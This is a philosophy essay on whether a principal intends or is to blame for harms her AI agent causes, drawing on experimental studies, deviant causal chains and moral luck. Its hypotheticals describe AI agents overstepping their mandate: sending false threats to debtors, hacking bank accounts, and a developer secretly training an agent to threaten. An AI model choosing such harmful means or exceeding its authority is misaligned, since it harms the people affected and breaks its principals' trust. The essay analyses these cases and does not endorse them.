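Study 1 used Knobe's four stories about Jake, and Quillien analysed the answers of 198 people. The mean rating for intentionality was 6.65 when Jake was skilled and 5.19 when he was lucky, and the mean ratings for causation were 6.56 and 5.35. Luck made less difference to both ratings when Jake killed his aunt. The causal rating was the best predictor of the intentionality rating, with a standardised coefficient of 0.46, against 0.33 for know-how and 0.14 for making the result more likely. The coefficient measures how closely two ratings are related when the others are held constant. But all four ratings followed a similar pattern, so Study 1 is only modest evidence for the causal account over its rivals.

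Study 2 tested Kraemer's puzzle about means and ends on 673 people. Some read about Joan's lever, and others read about Sally, who wins a car if a machine picks one of the few green balls from a container of mostly purple ones. Each participant rated either the means or the end.

| Mean rating, from 1 to 7 | Sally: green ball | Sally: car | Joan: path eight | Joan: Bill's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
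| She did it intentionally | 2.20 | 2.70 | 2.62 | 6.01 |
| It happened because she wanted it to | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.68 | 5.39 |
| She knows how to do it | 2.88 | 4.36 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| Her action made it more likely | 4.15 | 4.82 | 4.74 | 6.31 |

In Joan's story, the causal ratings closely follow the intentionality ratings. In Sally's, the causal ratings barely differ between the ball and the car, so Quillien concludes that at least part of the effect may have another source. Know-how ratings do differ between the ball and the car, which supports Pavese and Henne. But know-how does not explain why people judged Joan's killing so much more intentional than Sally's win, since they gave the two women fairly similar know-how ratings. The causal ratings for the killing and the win do differ greatly.

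Neither of the main philosophical views fits people's judgments of both stories. People denied that Sally won the car intentionally, as Kirley denies that the slot-machine player wins intentionally. But they firmly agreed that Joan killed Bill intentionally, although she had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding.

In Study 3, Liz wants a green gumball and presses button G, which normally selects from a container of mostly green ones. She either knows what the buttons do or picks a button at random. The machine either works normally or selects from a mostly purple container by mistake. In every version she gets a green gumball.

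The mean intentionality rating was 4.88 when Liz knew what the buttons did and 2.91 when she did not. It was 4.65 when the machine worked normally and 3.14 when it made a mistake. Quillien had also predicted that the mistake would matter more when Liz knew what the buttons did. If she picks a button at random, her wish does not explain why she pressed G, so it matters less how reliably G produces green gumballs. The results confirmed this prediction, and of the other three ratings, only causation showed the same pattern. Quillien analysed responses from only 142 of the 198 people he recruited, because the rest failed a comprehension question.

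Quillien argues that control cannot easily explain this result, because the mistake happens after Liz presses the button, when she no longer controls anything. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of control as the ability to intervene, which Frankfurt's coasting driver has. It is less of a problem for Shepherd, in whose account the success rate depends on everything that happens between the attempt and the result.

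Liz's random choice resembles the version of HOPING in which Mara would have used the agent anyway. In both cases the wish does not explain the action, so Study 3 supports the suggestion that Mara's reason for starting the run matters.

Quillien also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. He estimated that causal judgements accounted for 64% of the effect of skill on judgements of intentionality in Study 1, 45% of the difference between means and ends in Study 2, and 49% of the effect of the machine's mistake in Study 3. He warns that the analysis assumes, and cannot show, that causal judgements affect judgements of intentionality. The same figures could arise if people first decided whether an act was intentional and then gave a causal rating to match.

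In Studies 1 and 3, participants rated intentionality before causation, so their first answer may have influenced their second. But in Study 2 they rated causation first, and their causation ratings were still the best predictor.

A harder problem is that "it happened because she wanted it to" may mean little more than "she did it intentionally". Across the twelve combinations of conditions in the three studies, mean ratings of causation and intentionality had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. If people treat the two statements as nearly synonymous, this correlation does not explain why they call something intentional. Quillien can reply that he and German earlier found cases where the two judgements differ, as their theory predicts.

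### From gumball machines to AI agents

In these experiments, chance comes from a wild shot, a guess or a simple machine, whereas an AI agent can write a letter or decide how to pursue a goal. People might treat the agent like a gumball machine with a 2% chance of producing a threat, or they might think the agent's own choices make a difference.

An experiment could compare two stories with the same odds. In one, Mara's agent writes the letter itself and has a 2% chance of writing a threat. In the other, a simple program picks at random from fifty letters, 49 polite and one threatening. If people judged Mara differently in the two stories, the odds could not explain the difference.

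In HOPING, the harmful part of what Mara does is her means, a threat, whereas Joan's means, sending an arrow down path eight, is harmless in itself. Cova reports that people's judgements about means also depend on whether those means are good or bad, so people may find Mara's threat more intentional than Joan's choice of path. We cannot tell from Study 2 whether this effect would outweigh odds of 2%.

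The experiments closest to ACCEPTING concern side effects. In one of Knobe's best-known stories, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. According to Cova, 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

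Regret seems to affect whether people judge an outcome intentional. In a story by Mele and Cushman, which Cova also describes, a woman fills in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation, knowing that this will sadden the children who play there. She deeply regrets it, and most participants said that she did not make the children sad intentionally. People might therefore judge Mara in ACCEPTING differently depending on whether she regrets the risk or dismisses it. However, the chairman and the woman both expected the harm, whereas Mara expects a polite letter.

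### What ordinary judgements can settle

Even a perfect survey of what people call intentional might not show what intentional action is, because people could be misapplying the idea. Some researchers think this happens in the chairman's case, where people's wish to blame him may distort their answers. Cova replies that a similar pattern appears when the side effect is a fall in sales in New Jersey, even though participants blamed the company's head for the fall no more than they praised him for a rise.

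The answers people are offered also matter. When Guglielmo and Malle asked people to pick the most accurate description of what the chairman did, 86% chose one in which he *knowingly* harmed the environment, and only 1% chose *intentionally*. Cova tested this method on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his goal, which most philosophers would call intentional. People still rarely chose *intentionally*, so he doubts that the method is reliable. But his objection assumes that the philosophers are right to call harm used as a means intentional, so ordinary judgements alone cannot support it.

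These experiments are also limited as evidence about Mara because participants judged whether people did something *intentionally*, not whether they *intended* it. Only 28% of Knobe's participants said that the unskilled Jake hit the bull's-eye intentionally, but he was clearly trying to hit it, and the other participants may not have doubted that. The same could be true of Mara in HOPING.

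## Whether the AI agent's own choices break the link to the principal

So far we have treated Mara's agent mainly as a source of chance, like a die or a gumball machine. Unlike those, the agent also works out how to reach a goal. It reads Mara's instruction, chooses a threat as a way to get the invoice paid, and writes one. If that choice comes between her wish and the letter, perhaps the threat is the agent's doing and not hers.

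### How an intention can come true in the wrong way

In Davidson's example, a climber wants to drop his companion, and this wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot startles wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Neither man kills intentionally, although his wish for the death led to it.

The climber's chain goes wrong before he acts. His hands loosen, so he did not let go intentionally under any description. The gunman's chain goes wrong after he acts, since he aimed and fired intentionally and only what followed was outside his plan. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, shows the same contrast with a single goal. Robyn plans to get her cat off the windowsill by waving a hand in its face. In one version, the thought of its claws makes her hand shake, and the sight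 of this scares the cat away. In the other, she waves as planned, but this brings down a badly fitted ceiling fan, and the cat flees from the crash. She waves intentionally only in the version with the fan, and she does not intentionally move the cat in either.

If Mara's chain is deviant, it resembles the gunman's. She typed her instruction intentionally, whatever the agent did next. We still need to know how much of what followed she also did intentionally.

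### Attempts to describe the right route

One proposal is that events must match the person's plan. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil discusses Jerome Shaffer's version. Shaffer considered a man who wants to kill his uncle and, while driving recklessly, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Shaffer holds that if an end requires a means, a person achieves the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. The driver did not run anyone over intentionally, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

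Shaffer's condition gives the wrong result for Joan and her lever. Most people say that she killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally, and the condition does not allow both. Keil adds that hardly anything happens exactly as planned. In an example from Carl Ginet, a footballer shoots at the goal, and the ball goes in after the goalkeeper slightly deflects it. The footballer scored intentionally even though he did not plan the deflection.

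Another proposal is that the result must be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different result. A pianist who intends a different note presses a different key, but the climber's nervousness might have loosened both hands even if he had intended to let go with only his left.

Mara's agent is very sensitive to her words, and asking it to frighten debtors makes a threat far more likely. But in HOPING she keeps her hope to herself. Her hope may explain why she uses the agent at all, but it has no influence on which letter the agent writes.

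The last proposal, John Searle's, is that the intention must keep guiding events until the result. Keil replies that this excludes too much, because marksmen hit their targets intentionally even though nobody can guide a bullet in flight. A defender could say that the marksman guided the bullet in advance, by aiming. Mara's instruction also gives some guidance in advance, but it leaves far more open than a marksman's aim does.

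Barry thinks that all deviant chains involve a loss of control. He also argues that we cannot avoid the problem by explaining actions through their purposes instead of their causes. In one example, Andy, a terrible basketball player, throws the ball wildly in order to score. An onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch, which turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy threw the ball for the purpose of scoring, and he scored, but not intentionally, and any theory has to explain why.

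### Davidson's doubt

Davidson despaired of saying what "in the right way" means. If we could list conditions that excluded every deviant chain, we would have a strict law that a person acts intentionally whenever those conditions hold. He did not believe such laws connect beliefs and desires with behaviour.

Keil defends him. Alvin Goldman had hoped that brain scientists would fill in the details, but Keil objects that there is no natural difference between right and wrong causal routes. He compares the wrong ones, called deviant causal chains, to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them.

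Keil also explains that the problem is so hard because a plan, like a novel, leaves many things undetermined. Flaubert does not mention whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Likewise, the gunman's plan contained nothing about pigs, so the pigs did not contradict it. Only afterwards can he say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." On this account, a deviant chain departs from the plan as the person would fill it in after learning what happened.

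Keil holds people to what they would have answered if asked beforehand, to keep them from revising their intentions whenever the results embarrass them. He adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the person would have gone ahead in the same way had they known about the complication. The footballer would have taken the same shot, so he scored intentionally.

The test works less well when the complication is welcome. A gunman who only wants his enemy dead might happily have fired if he had known about the pigs, but the actual gunman, who didn't know about them, still did not kill intentionally. Keil can correctly reply that a gunman who knew about the pigs would have had a different plan that included them, but this is a reason not to judge the actual gunman by what the better-informed one would have done.

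### Chains that pass through a second agent

Mara's case differs from the gunman's because the causal chain runs through something with a goal of its own. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movements she intends. The movements are sensitive to her intentions, since a different intention would lead to a different movement. But Peacocke thinks the patient does not move intentionally, because she does not originate the movements. He therefore excludes every chain that runs through another person's intentions.

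John Bishop, who called such chains "heteromesial", thought that this excludes too many of them. Suppose that an assistant holds together two wires that connect the patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional act, but the patient still raises her own arm. According to Bishop, a second agent is a problem only if they pre-empt the first agent's control. The scientist does so because he alone decides how the patient's body moves, even if his policy is to do what she wants.

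Bishop proposed using feedback to tell the cases apart. When people act, they receive information about how the movement is going and adjust it. Bishop's test requires that if this information returns to anyone's brain, it returns to the patient's. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the scientist could pass the information on to her. If an assistant can carry signals from her brain to her arm, a scientist can carry feedback to her brain, and both brains would then receive it. The patient might also receive false feedback, from mirrors and fake images, that happened to help her make the right movement. Bishop's test would count this as her intentional action, although she succeeded by accident.

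Even without a reliable test, the contrast between the assistant and the scientist helps in judging Mara's case. The assistant can only hold on or let go, while the scientist determines which movement occurs. Mara's agent is more like the scientist, because it determines what the letter says.

But Peacocke and Bishop were asking whether a person moves her own body, and nobody doubts that Mara moved her own fingers. Results further from the body can be intentional even when they depend on someone else's actions. A manager who dictates a threatening letter for his assistant to type and post threatens the recipient intentionally, even though the assistant could have refused. Unlike Mara, however, the manager had already decided on the threat when he handed over the work.

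### Machines that carry out their designer's intentions

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that a machine can also pre-empt a person's control. In an example by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists secretly press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly, ensuring that he decides to murder Ms White. Buckareff thinks that Plum does not even make this decision intentionally, because the neuroscientists' intentions guide the process. He argues that the same problem arises if a designer programs an implanted device to carry out a person's intentions when those intentions align with the designer's. The device needs no intentions of its own, because it implements the designer's by proxy.

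Developers train AI agents to carry out some instructions and refuse others, but such limits do not seem enough to pre-empt the user's control. A driver whose car has a speed limiter still drives to work intentionally. If limits chosen by a developer were enough to pre-empt control, Mara would not intentionally send even a polite reminder through her agent, which is hard to believe.

Buckareff's cases also differ from Mara's. The neuroscientists interfere without Plum's knowledge and guarantee a result they want, whereas Mara knows about the agent and chose to use it, and its developer had no particular letter in mind. Buckareff allows that a reliable implant could replace damaged brain tissue without undermining Plum's agency. He says the same of neuroscientists who had pledged to help Plum achieve his own goals, and adds that they would share responsibility with him.

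The comparison would be much closer if the developer had secretly trained the agent to threaten debtors, perhaps to improve the success rate it advertises. The agent would then be carrying out the developer's plan when it made the threat, and Mara would have a good reason to say that the threat was not hers. But if the developer did not want threats either, the agent was not carrying out the developer's intention in place of Mara's.

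### Prosthesis, employee or instrument

Mara's agent makes too many choices to be like a prosthesis, which does only what its user's signals determine. It is more like a debt collector she might hire, who decides what to write and can choose a method because it serves her goal. But the collector is also responsible for his choices, so if he threatens a debtor, the debtor can blame him, and Mara can say that a free adult decided to do it. If the agent is not morally responsible, the debtor can't blame it and Mara can't say the same of it.

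Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, argues that we should think of such systems as instruments even if they are agents. He calls them "minimal agents", which represent their surroundings, have goals and act to achieve them, but cannot be morally responsible. Dogs and horses are also minimal agents, and people use them to guard houses and pull ploughs. Under existing norms, trainers must prepare an animal properly for its job and warn buyers about the dangers, and owners must not use it where the risk to others is too high.

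Köhler is replying to Sven Nyholm, who thinks that people and AI systems act together. Nyholm compares a person supervising a self-driving car to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Köhler answers with Bratman's account of shared intention, which requires each party to intend that they act together. A passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, while the car has only the goal of reaching an address and does its job without a shared intention.

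Köhler also compares a dog with a machine that behaves at random. If each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using one and using the other. Somebody might object that users cannot foresee what an AI system will do. Köhler replies that using a system is reckless if it could do serious harm and its behaviour is impossible to predict. If the system is reliable but imperfect, its users are in the same position as anyone who uses a tool that carries some risk.

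This is a good argument that an agent's choices do not relieve its user of responsibility, but it does not show that the user intended the outcome. A man who sets his dog on a burglar attacks the burglar intentionally, even though the dog chooses which leg to bite. If he sends the dog to fetch a newspaper and it bites the postman, he does not attack the postman intentionally, although he may be responsible for the bite. So even if the agent is Mara's instrument, we still need to know what she was using it to do.

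An agent may also hand parts of the work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that this increases the distance between what the user intended and what happens, and that users cannot reasonably check every agent in a long chain. It proposes that, at certain points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. Asking could also change what the user intends. If an agent tells Mara that it plans to threaten the debtor and she approves, the threat becomes part of her plan.

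### When the principal leaves the means open

Mara told the agent to get her overdue invoices paid but did not say how. A plan with so little detail is hard to depart from, so it is difficult to say whether the agent departed from hers. If she had asked for a polite reminder, a threat would clearly have departed from her plan.

We could conclude from this that Mara accepted every possible means by leaving the means open, so she intended whatever the agent did. We could also conclude the opposite, that she had no intention about the means, so she intended none of them.

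The first conclusion does not follow, because an outcome can be compatible with a plan without being part of it. Suppose Mara asks a taxi driver to take her to the station, and he drives past the park. She gets to the station intentionally, and the route past the park is one of many that her request allowed. But she does not intend to go past the park, since she never thought about it. Her silence about the route is not approval either, because she could not have listed every way of getting there that she would not want. Davidson pointed out that however detailed an intention is, there are always endless ways of fulfilling it that the person would not want.

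The second conclusion is closer to the truth, but it overlooks that an agent free to choose the means can still reach the end when one means fails. Suppose the debtor's email address no longer works, so the agent finds a new one, sends the reminder there, and Mara gets paid. She did not plan this, but it would be odd to say she got paid by accident, because the agent looked for another address in pursuit of the goal she gave it. The pigs' killing of the gunman's enemy, by contrast, had no connection to what the gunman wanted, since they would have stampeded even if he had been shooting at a tin can.

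The agent's choices can therefore strengthen the link between Mara's wish to be paid and the payment, because an agent that can get around obstacles will get her paid in many circumstances. But the same freedom makes it harder for her to know which means the agent will use. Delegation gives her more ways to get paid intentionally, but it does not make her intend each of them.

Lumer's test seems too strict when the agent takes a route that the principal would reject. By that test, if Mara would not have started the run had she known it would end in a threat, the chain was deviant, and she did not even get paid intentionally. But if her taxi driver knocks down a cyclist on the way to the station, she still gets there intentionally, even though she would have taken another taxi had she known. Somebody who accepts the test could reply that hitting the cyclist did not help her to arrive, whereas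 the threat made the debtor pay. This difference leaves some doubt about whether Mara got paid intentionally, but either way she did not intend the threat.

Her intention also depends on what she takes for granted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists ways delegation can fail, including an agent misinterpreting its mandate and authority expanding beyond its intended scope. An agent can exceed its mandate without contradicting its instructions. For example, most people who ask someone to collect a debt assume that the collector will stay within the law. The table gives the verdicts that seem most plausible for a run that ends in a threat and a payment.

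| Mara's instruction | Does she get paid intentionally? | Does she intend the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| "Send a polite reminder" | Doubtful, since the agent ignored her plan | No |
| "Get this invoice paid", assuming that the agent will stay within the law | Probably | No |
| "Get this invoice paid", not caring how | Yes | Not specifically, but she intends the agent to use whatever works |
| "Frighten him if you have to" | Yes | Yes, if nothing milder will work |

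The third row is the hardest. Keil doubts that a person can intend a result while accepting any route to it. A person's plan cannot include an event that they could not have foreseen, and accepting the event afterwards does not make it part of the plan. He is probably right about unforeseeable events such as the one with the pigs. But threats are an obvious way to make people pay, so a principal who does not care how the agent gets the money has probably considered something like them. She does not yet intend a threat in particular, but if the agent then threatens the debtor, she can hardly say that she didn't mean to do it that way.

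A principal's plan may include much more than her instruction does, so she can intend something bad even if she keeps the instruction short. If Mara writes "get this invoice paid" because she expects a threat and does not want to ask for one in writing, the threat is part of her plan, even though she left it out of the message. The short instruction makes her intention harder to prove but doesn't change it. Criminal courts also have to look beyond the words of an instruction, and they have their own rules for harm that comes about by an unexpected route.

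### How people divide causation and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes five experiments by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado on a case much like Mara's. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides, without further instruction, to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

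In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. With low AI agency, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. With medium agency, he sets the goal and the AI picks the means. With high agency, he only mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the AI picks both the goal and the means. A third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles in the low and medium versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

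| Story | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Brown's ratings fell by more than 30 points when the AI chose the means, and didn't change significantly further when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado attribute this mainly to the AI's autonomy. But the low-agency story also describes Brown as "malicious" and has him ask for a crime, so his higher ratings there may reflect his intentions as much as the AI's lack of freedom.

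Reversing the roles showed that people do not treat human and AI choices alike. When one party made a vague request and the other decided to hack, participants gave a human requester a causal rating of 51 and an AI requester 27. When one party told the other to hack, participants rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, where both parties were human, people generally picked the one who carried out the act. Giving an order to an AI may therefore reduce a person's perceived causal role less than giving it to a human subordinate would, although this comparison is between separate studies.

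The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In the version where the AI picks the means, Brown's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 when the story added a developer who had failed to test the system properly, even though Brown now also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. In another experiment, the AI was split into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's causal rating was only 25, and his blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. People might likewise judge Mara more leniently if they heard about her agent's separate parts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such judgements. All five experiments used the same bank-hacking scenario, and participants were never told the odds that the AI would commit a crime.

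People may blame an AI system because they think it has a guilty mind. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

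Participants ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three, and judged their actions about equally wrong. They seemed to mean this literally, because when Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, participants did not prefer them for the robot any more than for the human. Many people may therefore see an AI agent as more like a hired collector than a tool. This does not refute Köhler, because people can be wrong about what a robot knows, and he already accepts that such systems have a simple kind of mind.

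When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody fell ill, which is the reverse of how people usually judge humans. The effect was small, and it was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real harm occurs, people start looking for a human to hold responsible. In Mara's case a human is easy to find, but Stuart and Kneer asked participants only about Jarvis, so the results don't show whether participants would have blamed somebody else instead.

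## Whether a lucky or unlucky result changes blame

Suppose Lena runs a firm like Mara's and uses the same agent. Both know that it sends a threat on 2% of runs, and neither wants it to. They give it the same instruction at the same settings. Lena's agent sends a polite reminder, but Mara's sends a false threat of criminal charges. The two cases differ only in the random draw, yet many people would blame Mara more.

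### Nagel's conflict

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made cases in which luck seems to affect blame famous in two articles in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) begins with the control principle, under which we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if the only differences between them are outside their control. This seems right when we learn that somebody pushed the woman who stepped on our toes. But we also blame murderers more than attempted murderers, even if the intended victim survived only because he tripped as the bullet arrived.

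If it is correct to judge Mara more harshly than Lena, this is a case of *resultant* moral luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Nagel thought that luck also affects people's circumstances, their characters and the causes of their choices. Mara might never have used the agent if a friend had not recommended it, and she did not choose to be someone who tolerates a 2% risk. If we excuse people for everything that depends on such factors, we can't blame them for anything. Anyone who applies the control principle to the random draw therefore needs a reason not to apply it to these other kinds of luck.

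### Agent-regret

Williams's blameless lorry driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret about the child's death, which a bystander will not. Agent-regret involves the thought that it would have been much better if *I* had acted otherwise, and people often express it by offering to make up for the harm. Mara can feel agent-regret about the threat, but Lena has no harm to regret, though she may feel uneasy about the risk she took.

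Some philosophers use such feelings to explain why moral luck seems to exist. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Norvin Richards's example of a parent meeting the girl who accidentally dropped their baby. The parent ought to find the meeting distressing, even knowing nobody could have held on. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of what we do, including those we are not to blame for. On this view, we rightly expect more from Mara than from Lena, but we mistake that expectation for a judgement that Mara is more to blame.

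Michael Moore objects that if people should blame themselves more when they do more harm, we have good reason to think they really are more blameworthy. This objection is fair against anyone who says Mara should feel guiltier than Lena. It does not apply to agent-regret, because the lorry driver feels it despite having done nothing wrong. Mara may also owe the debtor some repair whether or not she is more to blame, just as a careful customer who breaks something in a shop usually pays for it. Zellentin discusses this example in *Outcome Responsibility* (2018).

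But agent-regret cannot fully explain why results affect blame. Darren Domsky points out that we judge people who cause harm to be more blameworthy, as well as wanting them to blame themselves more, and that judgement needs an explanation too.

### Why results might not affect blame

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is to blame for from how much the person is to blame. Mara is responsible for a false threat and a frightened debtor, and Lena is not. But they took the same risk for the same reasons, so Zimmerman would say they are equally to blame. On his view, the debtor has a complaint against Mara that nobody has against Lena, but Mara is not a worse person than Lena.

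Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to other kinds of luck. He imagines that George kills Henry over an insult. Georg does not kill Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and never hears Henrik's insults. If Georg would otherwise have freely killed him, Zimmerman thinks Georg is as much to blame as George, although there is nothing he is to blame *for*. This reasoning has the implication, which is hard to believe, that a man who would gladly have accepted the agent's 2% risk but never heard of the agent is as blameworthy as Mara.

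Most philosophers who reject moral luck reject it only for results. David Lewis gives a reason in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Two people who would both give in to temptation act differently if only one of them is tempted, whereas whether a shot hits or misses makes no difference to how the shooter acts. Likewise, Mara and Lena had both finished acting before their agents sampled anything. The distinction between what a principal does and what results is less clear if she watches the run and could stop it, because failing to step in is then also something she does.

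In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery distinguish blame from punishment, citing David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, who argued against moral luck in 2007. In their view, blame should depend only on moral responsibility, whereas punishment may also depend on deterrence, prevention or what is good for society. So a good reason to punish Mara more would not show that she is more to blame.

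In a later article, Enoch compares moral with rational assessment. A basketball coach has to decide who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge from the odds she had whether she chose sensibly, without knowing whether the shot went in. Enoch thinks we care about such judgements partly because they help us predict what people will do. If we were choosing between Mara and Lena to run another firm's collections, we could not learn from this morning's letters which of them was more careful.

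Matt Talbert offers a different argument, based on the two assassins whose bullets would each have been enough to kill. How much each assassin contributed to the death depends on which theory of causation one accepts, but nobody who changed their theory would conclude that the assassins were more or less blameworthy. Talbert infers that how much a person contributed causally does not affect how much they are to blame. Since a result could affect blame only through the person's causal connection to it, he concludes that the result doesn't affect blame either.

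### Why results might affect blame

Moore begins with the fact that we resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when we cause harm than when we only risk it. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. He also thinks philosophers misunderstand the word "luck", which ordinarily means something freakish, not just something outside a person's control. A gunman who hits his target is not lucky merely because no hurricane blew the bullet away.

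This defence applies better to the gunman's case than to Mara's. Moore agrees that freakish luck should not affect moral judgment, and a result with a 2% chance is closer to the hurricane than to an ordinary hit. His account may therefore excuse Mara for a single run.

Michael Otsuka gives results a more limited role. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. If they did, their degree of blame can depend on how much harm they do. A careful driver who hits a dog is not blameworthy, but a reckless driver who hits one may be more blameworthy than a reckless driver who gets home safely. Otsuka's view fits AI agents well because it distinguishes between two principals whose agents both sent threats. In ACCEPTING, Mara took a gamble that she could have declined, so the threat can add to her blame. The threat could not add to her blame if she had tested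 the agent thoroughly and found nothing.

Otsuka supports this by saying that the owner of the dead dog can reasonably resent the driver more than an owner whose dog escaped can. But Zimmerman's distinction also explains this difference. Mara's debtor can resent both the risk and the threat, while Lena's can resent only the risk. The fact that Mara's debtor has more to resent does not show that Mara is more to blame for taking the risk.

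Robert Hartman argues that if luck in circumstances can affect blame, luck in results can too. He imagines three people who each have one chance to shoot someone. The first sneezes and never pulls the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her target. Hartman thinks the first is less blameworthy than the second, although only luck separates them, so by analogy the second is less blameworthy than the third. A principal whose internet connection fails just as she is about to start the agent is like the person who sneezes. One reply is that she is no less to blame than Lena, since she had made the same decision and only the failed connection stopped her. If so, Hartman cannot use his first comparison to show that luck in results affects blame.

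Overall, the case against moral luck seems stronger when two people knowingly took the same risk. Everything Moore and Otsuka point to is compatible with Mara being to blame for more things, but not to a higher degree.

### Results as evidence of carelessness

We rarely know how careful somebody was. Several philosophers think we blame people more when things go badly because the harm is evidence that they were careless.

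A bad result can be strong evidence. Suppose that half of all principals run their agents with a 2% chance of a threat, and the other half take precautions that reduce it to 0.04%. If all we know about a principal is that her agent sent a threat, the probability that she belongs to the careless half is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0004) = 98%

A good result is almost no evidence that the user was careful. If a user's agent sends a polite letter, the probability that the user is careless falls only from 50% to 49.5%. So it would be reasonable to suspect Mara of carelessness after the threat, but not to conclude from the polite letter that Lena was careful.

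Results are useful evidence of blame only when we lack better evidence. Lewis considers whether to punish successful criminals more because success suggests a more determined attempt, but he rejects this reasoning as too rough. He says that even if old criminals were generally more determined than young ones, we would still think it unjust to punish people according to their age. We should look at the other evidence about what each person did.

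With an AI agent, that evidence can be unusually good. If Mara kept a copy of her instruction and settings, an investigator could run the same task 1,000 times without sending the letters. A 2% risk would produce about 20 threats, enough to place the true rate roughly between 1% and 3%. The original threat would then add almost nothing to what we know about the risk. If the same test on Lena's agent gave the same rate, we could no longer justify blaming Mara more by saying she probably took a bigger risk.

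The repeated runs have to use new seeds, because the original seed would reproduce the threat. They also have to use the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

Lewis distinguishes the objective chance of a harm from the chance that a person had reason to expect, and from the chance that they actually expected. Repeated runs measure only the first, even if they measure it perfectly, and blame depends more on the other two. In UNAWARE, a threat is still some evidence that Mara did too little testing, since a principal who had tested more would have been more likely to find the problem. Her test records would be better evidence. So if results matter only as evidence, the more we learn about what Mara and Lena each knew and did, the less reason we have to treat them differently.

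Results also become better evidence as their number grows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rachel McKinnon attributes to luck any difference between the actual and expected proportion of successes in a series, although we cannot say which particular results were lucky. Over 300 runs, Mara should expect six threats to debtors. If there are nine, three are due to bad luck, but we cannot say which three. Over a million runs, the number of threats would very probably be within 300 of the expected 20,000. Luck therefore makes a large difference between two small firms that each use an agent once, but hardly any between two large companies that each use one many times.

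### Experiments on blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk. In Massachusetts, the one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who kills a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison. To find out which moral judgements depend on results, Cushman varied three things in a set of short stories. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she believes the heat will burn him, and whether he gets burned or lets go in time.

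Each group of 160 people answered one kind of question. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These answers suggest that people would judge Mara's and Lena's actions about equally wrong but would blame and punish Mara more. Belief still mattered more than the result on every question, so what the two women knew would probably matter more to people than which letter went out.

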